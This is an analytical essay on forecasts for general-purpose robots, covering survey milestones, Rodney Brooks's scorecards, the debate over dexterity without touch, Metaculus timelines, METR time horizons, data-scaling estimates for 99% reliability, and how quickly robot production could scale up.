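| Turning a key | Yes | Doubtful, as the company's test tasks averaged about 52% | Not shown |
| Picking warehouse items | Yes | Yes, over 99% | Many objects, but in a prepared workplace |
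| Assembling furniture | Fragments only | No | No |

By the first standard, folding laundry was achievable long before the 2016 survey. In 2010, a Berkeley robot folded 50 towels in a row, taking about 25 minutes for each. The survey's participants may have thought that robots only needed to be faster.

### Do the Beijing races settle the running question?

The 2025 half-marathon in Beijing clearly did not meet the forecast milestone, since most of the humanoids failed to finish. The 2026 race very nearly meets it. The winning robot ran 21.1 kilometers in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, an average of just under 12 minutes per 5 kilometers. Joshua Cheptegei's 2020 world record for 5,000 meters on a track is 12 minutes and 35 seconds.

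The race was longer than the 5 kilometers in the survey, and the robot beat a record rather than the fastest runners in person. But a laboratory whose robot can hold this pace for 21 kilometers could surely enter it in a 5-kilometer race within a year, which is enough to count as "feasible". The survey didn't specify how often the robot has to finish or whether a person may steer it. If one good run is enough, robots reached this milestone in April 2026, about two years before the combined date from the 2016 survey and six years before the date from 2022.

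### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, put unusually specific dates on his predictions about driverless cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to grade them every January until 2050 (Brooks, 2018). Many give a year before which something will not happen. He didn't expect a robot that can get around almost any American home to be demonstrated in a laboratory before 2026, sold as an expensive product before 2030, or sold at an affordable price before 2035. He also didn't expect dexterous robot hands to be generally available before 2030.

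In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up pretty well but were slightly too optimistic overall, though he thinks many readers in 2018 found them very pessimistic. He is grading himself, and a prediction that something won't happen before a certain year is easy to get right if most technologies arrive late. He also admits to missing some rapid progress, including the emergence of large language models as the next big development in AI and how quickly SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 launches.

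Brooks has a separate category for achievements that look complete but depend on people whose role the companies don't disclose. He discusses a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked intersections. Waymo explained that the cars could treat such lights as stop signs but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm this, and that the requests had piled up. A service that is normally driverless can therefore still need many people during a disruption.

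In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks retired the original tables in mid-2026 because few dated events remained and many technologies had developed in unexpected directions. He will keep grading the five broader predictions first posted in March 2025 and repeated in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. In one, he predicts that the dexterity of deployed humanoids will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers find new mechanical designs.

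### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

Brooks gave his reasons in the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). People rely heavily on touch to handle objects. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and someone with numbed fingertips takes about four times as long to pick up and light a match. Many humanoid companies train their robots mainly on video, which doesn't record touch.

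Brooks also points out that neural networks learned to recognize speech and images after engineers had spent decades working out how to record and process sound and pictures. Engineers have no comparable tradition for touch. He thinks more video won't solve the problem, because the missing data is of a different kind.

Robots have done more without touch than this argument would suggest. The Physical Intelligence robot turned its key without force sensing. In Nvidia's *EgoScale* tests, more video of human hands made robots much better at tasks such as using a syringe. People who steer robots remotely usually can't feel the objects either, yet in Physical Intelligence's tests most of their attempts to fold shirts with unfamiliar robot arms succeeded. Cameras can evidently give a person or a network some of the missing information, such as when cloth stretches or an object begins to slip.

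These examples don't show that cameras are enough for human dexterity. The key task took about five times as long as it would take a person, and Nvidia's robots left many attempts incomplete. Vulcan, which handles fragile items commercially, has touch sensors. Companies could accept Brooks's diagnosis and start recording touch, as some makers of gloves for collecting robot data already do. He would then be right about current methods but wrong about 2036. His prediction will be hard to grade because "pathetic" doesn't correspond to any particular test.

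### Promises from the industry

Companies have made much bolder predictions, especially about cars. In August 2016, Ford announced it would have a car without a steering wheel in ride-hailing services by 2021. A month later, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. None of these predictions came true. General Motors closed its driverless taxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, and Tesla's robotaxis didn't pass their first million unsupervised miles until 2026.

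Waymo came closer to meeting its plan, which was to open a driverless taxi service in the Phoenix area in 2018. It started a paid service on time, but with safety drivers, and opened the driverless service nearly two years late.

Humanoid companies have a shorter record of forecasts. In July 2024, Musk predicted that Tesla would have useful humanoids working inside the company in 2025. In January 2026, he told investors that Tesla's factories were not yet using its Optimus robot in any material way. CATL's humanoids suggest that he was nearly right about when some company would have useful humanoids, at least for one repetitive job in one kind of factory.

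### Which skills came early and which came late

Participants in the 2016 survey came close to predicting how many milestones AI would reach by early 2023, but partly because their errors canceled out. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and programming and slower in robotics and game playing. Levermore estimated that they had expected about 9 of the 32 milestones by then, and he counted 10. He also calculated a Brier score for their forecasts, which averages the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. They scored 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

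Participants in 2023 still got the order wrong, expecting a robot to wire a house ten years before AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. No robot is close to wiring a house, but Live Science (September 2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reports that OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

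Spatial skills that don't involve handling objects also arrived earlier than forecast. The 2016 participants expected AI to be able to turn a short video into a 3D scene, and show it from a new angle, in about 2028. Levermore judged that AI could do this by February 2023. The training data for this skill came from internet images and scanned rooms, and the data for running came from simulators. Nobody had a comparable source of data for laundry or LEGO, so these forecasters may well have underestimated how much the lack of data would matter.

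Another answer from the 2023 survey fits this explanation. Participants estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input, and on average they thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed it the most. Someone who expects cheaper computing to drive progress everywhere will probably expect skilled robot hands too soon. But the answers varied widely, the question was about AI in general, and nobody asked the participants how they had chosen their dates for laundry.

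Companies missed their dates for driverless cars mainly because they underestimated how long it would take to get from an impressive demonstration to a service that is safe without a driver. Brooks blames such mistakes on people who assume that research, publicity and large-scale deployment all move at the same speed. A lack of data doesn't explain the missed dates, since developers could record plenty of driving, and a minivan had steered itself across most of the United States in 1995.

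## Forecasts of when general robot skills will arrive

Earlier forecasts for general-purpose robots have missed their dates, and those still open in December 2026 range from that month to the 2040s. They differ partly because people define such robots differently. Some mean a robot that succeeds at most of the chores it tries, while others mean one that can work alone in any home.

### Open forecasts

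The widest set of forecasts comes from Metaculus (2024), a website that combines its users' predictions. These are its medians from October 2025, with ranges covering the middle half of the combined forecast.

| Question | Forecasters | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When will a reliable and general household robot be developed?" | 53 on Metaculus | August 2032 | April 2029 to June 2038 |
| "When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?" | 219 on Metaculus | March 2027 | April 2025 to January 2030 |
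| When will "Tesla Bots" be available to US consumers? | 161 on Metaculus | May 2029 | July 2027 to June 2033 |
| When will a robot be able to change diapers? | Metaculus users | July 2041 | n/a |

Today's medians would probably be earlier, because forecasters have become more optimistic. The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* is about a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. Forecasters put the chance at 42 to 45% in October 2025 and 74% in July 2026. Many humanoids already cost less than $20,000, so the answer may depend on how strictly the judges define learning from video.

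Metaculus users have also brought forward their date for the first "general AI system". In February 2026 they forecast April 2033, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki, and by July they forecast November 2030. To qualify, a system with suitable robot hardware must be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The other requirements involve conversation, exam questions and programming, which models are already strong at, so the date may well depend on when a system can assemble the car.

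In December 2025, a play-money prediction market, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, put the chance of such a robot before 2030 at 49%. The range in the first row of the table implies about 30%, although the two groups considered nearly the same question two months apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a more select group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert saw an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 and, if it does arrive, expected it in 2050. The panel's definition covers only non-physical work, so this is not a forecast for robots, although people sometimes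 quote such dates as if they were. The definition also requires a system to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals in every non-physical occupation. That strict requirement may be why the date is twenty years later than the one on Metaculus, even though the Metaculus definition includes a robot.

Industry forecasts usually come from people with a financial interest in robotics. Caixin Global's *Bringing humanoid robots to market* (2026) reports estimates ranging from 2027 to a decade away for when humanoids will reach market scale. The 2027 estimate comes from Wang Xiaogang, chair of the robot company ACE Robotics. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, has said that robotics' "ChatGPT moment" is here. In Smart Industry's *Robotics isn’t having its ChatGPT moment just yet*, the investor Sandesh Patnam replies that training robots on recorded demonstrations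 will take years, if not decades, to make them reliable. Patnam recommends pre-training on internet video instead, and as a technology investor may also have a financial interest in which approach succeeds.

### Human speed and 90% reliability by the end of 2026

The forecast with the nearest date is in Jacob Rintamaki's essay *The One Nine Thesis*, from early 2026. Rintamaki wrote that by the end of 2026 robots could handle objects at human speed with "one nine", or 90%, of general-purpose reliability in the real world. He argued that developers could improve robots in many ways at once, including simulation, internet video, data from robots at work and more inference compute. The robot maker 1X, for example, had used only 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of teleoperation for a recent model, and Rintamaki thought such amounts could grow more than a hundredfold within the year.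 He called his claim very provocative and said that the tests needed to check it were still primitive.

With less than four weeks left, robots have reached this level only on selected jobs. Generalist AI's GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on tasks the company chose, and CATL says its humanoids plug in battery cables at human speed with 99% reliability. Success rates are much lower in more general tests. Xiaomi's largest model succeeded 79% of the time in unfamiliar rooms, on four tasks it had trained on, and π0.7's success rates on new tasks were mostly 60 to 80%. In February, Epoch AI found that robots typically took 3 to 10 times as long as people. The claim will be wrong unless a company reveals something far better this month. Rintamaki was right about the data, though, since Dyna Robotics had a million hours of first-person video by August.

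### Task length as a measure of progress

Forecasts would be easier if robots' skill had a single measure that rose steadily. For software, the nonprofit METR (2026) uses the length of the tasks that an AI model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures each task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it. The model attempts the same tasks, and researchers fit a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, a model that succeeds at 90% of five-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 10% of twelve-hour tasks has a horizon of one hour. The model may finish much faster than a person would.

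METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the longest horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In a follow-up study, METR's researchers applied the method to other fields and found similar exponential trends but very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. At that ratio, a model that can do five-hour programming tasks can do only three- to eight-minute tasks on a screen. If both horizons double every seven months, screen work is about three to four years behind programming.

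Physical work appears to be even further behind. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. That horizon would reach an hour in mid-2028 if it doubled every seven months, or in mid-2031 if it doubled every fourteen. These dates rest on a single task and assumed doubling rates.

These forecasts also give dates for succeeding half the time, which is too unreliable for tasks such as carrying hot coffee. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that horizons depend strongly on the reliability required. METR doesn't estimate horizons for 99% success, because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%. Varied software tasks are already expensive to create,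 and a comparable test for household robots would require about 300 different chores of each length in real homes.

### How much data would 99% reliability take?

Another way to forecast is to extend a scaling curve. Xiaomi's experiments are the best available for this because they measured success on real robots in unfamiliar rooms. The failure rate fell from 47% with 2,500 hours of handheld-gripper data to 25% with 20,000 hours. That is three doublings, so each doubling multiplied the failure rate by

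(25 / 47)^(1/3) = 0.81

Getting from 25% to 1% means cutting failures 25-fold. The number of further doublings is

ln(25) / −ln(0.81) = 15.3

and the total amount of data is 20,000 × 2^15.3, or about 800 million hours. By coincidence, this is just over 90,000 years of experience, close to Goldberg's 100,000-year gap.

Collecting 800 million hours of data would take over 1,500 years at 10,000 hours a week, roughly Generalist AI's pace in late 2025. But Generalist AI's dataset nearly doubled in the five months to April 2026, when it reached 500,000 hours. If it kept doubling every six months, it would reach 800 million hours around August 2031.

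Such growth would be hard to keep up. Half of the data would have to come in the last six months, and recording 400 million hours in that time would take about 400,000 people working full time. Rintamaki says companies pay $40 to $60 an hour for high-quality data. At $50, the whole dataset would cost $40 billion, although simple video is much cheaper. Robots that record while they work for customers could solve the problem, since a fleet of 100,000 would supply that much data in less than a year and a half.

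### Changing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the four household tasks are representative, that each doubling of the data keeps removing the same share of failures, and that algorithms don't improve. The table varies the first two assumptions, along with the size of the network and the reliability required. The last column assumes that the stock of data starts at 500,000 hours and doubles every six months.

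| Case | Data needed | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 800 million hours | 5.3 years |
| Each doubling removes 25% of failures instead of 19% | 47 million hours | 3.3 years |
| Each doubling removes 15% | 18 billion hours | 7.6 years |
| Xiaomi's largest network, with 21% failures at 20,000 hours | 450 million hours | 4.9 years |
| Unfamiliar tasks, using Sartor and Thompson's average exponent | 11 trillion hours | 12 years |
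| 90% reliability instead of 99% | 410,000 hours | None, since Generalist AI already has more |

A small error in the measured rate changes the data requirement enormously. The original rate comes from only three doublings and fairly few robot trials, so a true rate of 15% or 25% would not be surprising. Extrapolating the curve can also give implausible results. For unfamiliar tasks, it gives 11 trillion hours, or about 1,300 hours of recording from every person alive. The failure rate may also have a floor. If a worn gripper caused failures in 2% of attempts, no amount of data would bring the rate down to 1%.

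The last row is more encouraging. On Xiaomi's curve, reaching 90% success at these four tasks in new rooms takes less data than Generalist AI had in April. Reaching 99% takes nearly 2,000 times as much data as reaching 90%. Robots could therefore reach Rintamaki's first nine soon on familiar chores, but most of the work would remain.

The assumption about algorithms matters most. If better methods halved the data needed every year, a company that had 500,000 hours of data and kept adding 10,000 hours a week would reach the equivalent of 800 million hours in about seven and a half years. Without those improvements, it would take more than 1,500 years. The halving rate is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how fast data efficiency is improving in robotics.

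GEN-1 reached 99% reliability on some tasks with about 500,000 hours of pre-training data, 1/1,600 of what the calculation requires. However, GEN-1 had extra training on each of those tasks, while Xiaomi's robots got no practice in the rooms where they were tested. This suggests that a factory that trains a robot for one job can have 99% reliability long before a household can expect it from a new robot without further training.

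### Errors over many steps

Even a 1% failure rate per step is high if a job has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the job, a job of n steps succeeds with probability p^n.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A robot that cleans a kitchen in 50 steps can fail only about once in 5,000 steps if it is to succeed 99% of the time. The tests in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* show on a smaller scale how occasional failed steps lower the completion rate for whole tasks. After fine-tuning on four new tasks, the robot got an average of 90% of the way through them but finished them only 75% of the time. When loading a washing machine, it got 96% of the way on average and finished 80% of the time.

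Retries can greatly improve a robot's chance of finishing a long task. If a robot with 90% success per step notices every failure and can try once more, its success per step rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 0.5% to 61%. A second retry raises that chance to 95%. Retries only help when the robot can recover from the failure, as it can after dropping a sock but not after dropping a glass.

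The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but often they aren't. METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of software tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. If robots behave similarly, a robot with 90% average reliability may do most chores almost perfectly but be unable to open one particular cupboard. Retrying would not help it open the cupboard, but its owner could learn which jobs to trust it with.

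### The case for early arrival

People who expect capable robots within a few years can point first to the rapid growth of training data. The best reply is that it is easier to collect more hours of data than more useful experience. For example, another million hours of people washing dishes will do little to help a robot repair a tap.

Robots also need much less data for each new task than they did a year ago, and Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 can learn simple tasks from a few minutes of recordings. Although the GEN-1.5 test used easier tasks, this reduction is the strongest argument for the early arrival of general robot skills, because it weakens any forecast that extends a fixed scaling curve. Sceptics can reply that Generalist AI tested its own models on tasks it had selected, so the results may overstate how much robots have improved at other tasks.

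Michael argues that general AI models might then remove much of the remaining need for robot data by building better simulators or extracting movements from video. In the ameliakmichael post, Michael mentions that Figure trained a robot to navigate using only first-person video of people. But the software that moved the robot's body still came from teleoperation and simulation, and people had recorded the video specifically for the navigation training. So far, this is evidence that video can replace robot data for navigation, but it doesn't show the same for using hands.

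Robots have recently improved faster than experts expected. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of challenges for humanoids, ranging from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Holson thought home robots were 15 years away, yet robots beat the test within months. Each challenge requires only one good performance, however. Physical Intelligence's robot, for example, opened a door with a key, one of Holson's hardest challenges, but probably could not do so reliably.

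### The case for late arrival

The argument for a later date is based on experience with self-driving cars. Patnam writes that the first 90% of self-driving came fairly quickly and that each step through the last 10% was harder and more expensive. Robots that work with their hands may follow the same path. Xiaomi's curve fits this pattern, with a nearly 2,000-fold increase in data between 90% and 99%. But a household robot doesn't have to be as reliable as a driverless car, since it can stop when it is unsure, ask its owner, or postpone a task.

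Patnam also argues that robots face a harder problem than cars, because a car has only a few possible actions at any moment while a robot has countless possible movements. This is probably true of a robot that must do everything, but a robot can be useful without doing everything, and many chores share the same movements. Robots are also getting better at reusing skills they have learned, although even Xiaomi's model still fails at most new combinations of kitchen tasks.

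Hardware could cause delays even if the software becomes good enough. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, the professional forecaster Ľuboš Saloky says humanoids are experimental and have high energy use, limited speed, high costs, and immature perception and dexterity. Some of these problems are specific to humanoids. A robot on wheels doesn't spend energy on staying upright, and one that folds laundry at a table can be plugged into the wall. Immature dexterity is harder to avoid, since every general-purpose robot needs some kind of hand.

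This evidence better supports early forecasts for familiar chores that a person can check afterwards. Several companies could plausibly reach 90% success on these chores in new homes within a year or two. Later forecasts are more plausible for robots that work alone in any home and handle unfamiliar jobs, because such robots need both high reliability and good transfer, and no company has yet shown the two together.

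### From the first capable robot to millions

The date when a laboratory first builds a robot with general skills is different from the date when most people could have one. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from a future in which robots can suddenly do most manual work. Developers could copy the software at once, but building the robots would still require factories and components.

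In Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one participant expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. The other points out that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, though these aren't very useful yet. This production gives manufacturers a head start, so the first really capable robot may be a machine someone already owns, running updated software, rather than a prototype.

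AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026) reports a forecast by the market research firm Berg Insight. If companies ship 20,000 humanoids in 2026, shipments would have to grow about 67% a year to reach 26 million in 2040. Total shipments would then be around 65 million by the end of 2040, or fewer than one robot for every hundred people.

Other forecasters expect faster growth at first. In October 2025, Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) estimated, based on forecasts from only 23 people, that 3.47 million humanoids would be sold for domestic tasks before 2031. Growth of 67% a year from 20,000 would give only about 360,000 humanoids for all purposes by then.

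Rules and habits can slow adoption further. A superforecaster interviewed in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares driverless cars to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies must deal with new regulations in each city. Brooks takes the longest view, arguing that technologies such as domestic electricity and container shipping needed more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to reshape the economy. Software updates could make robots spread faster than shipping containers did, but families would still have to buy the robots and trust them at home.
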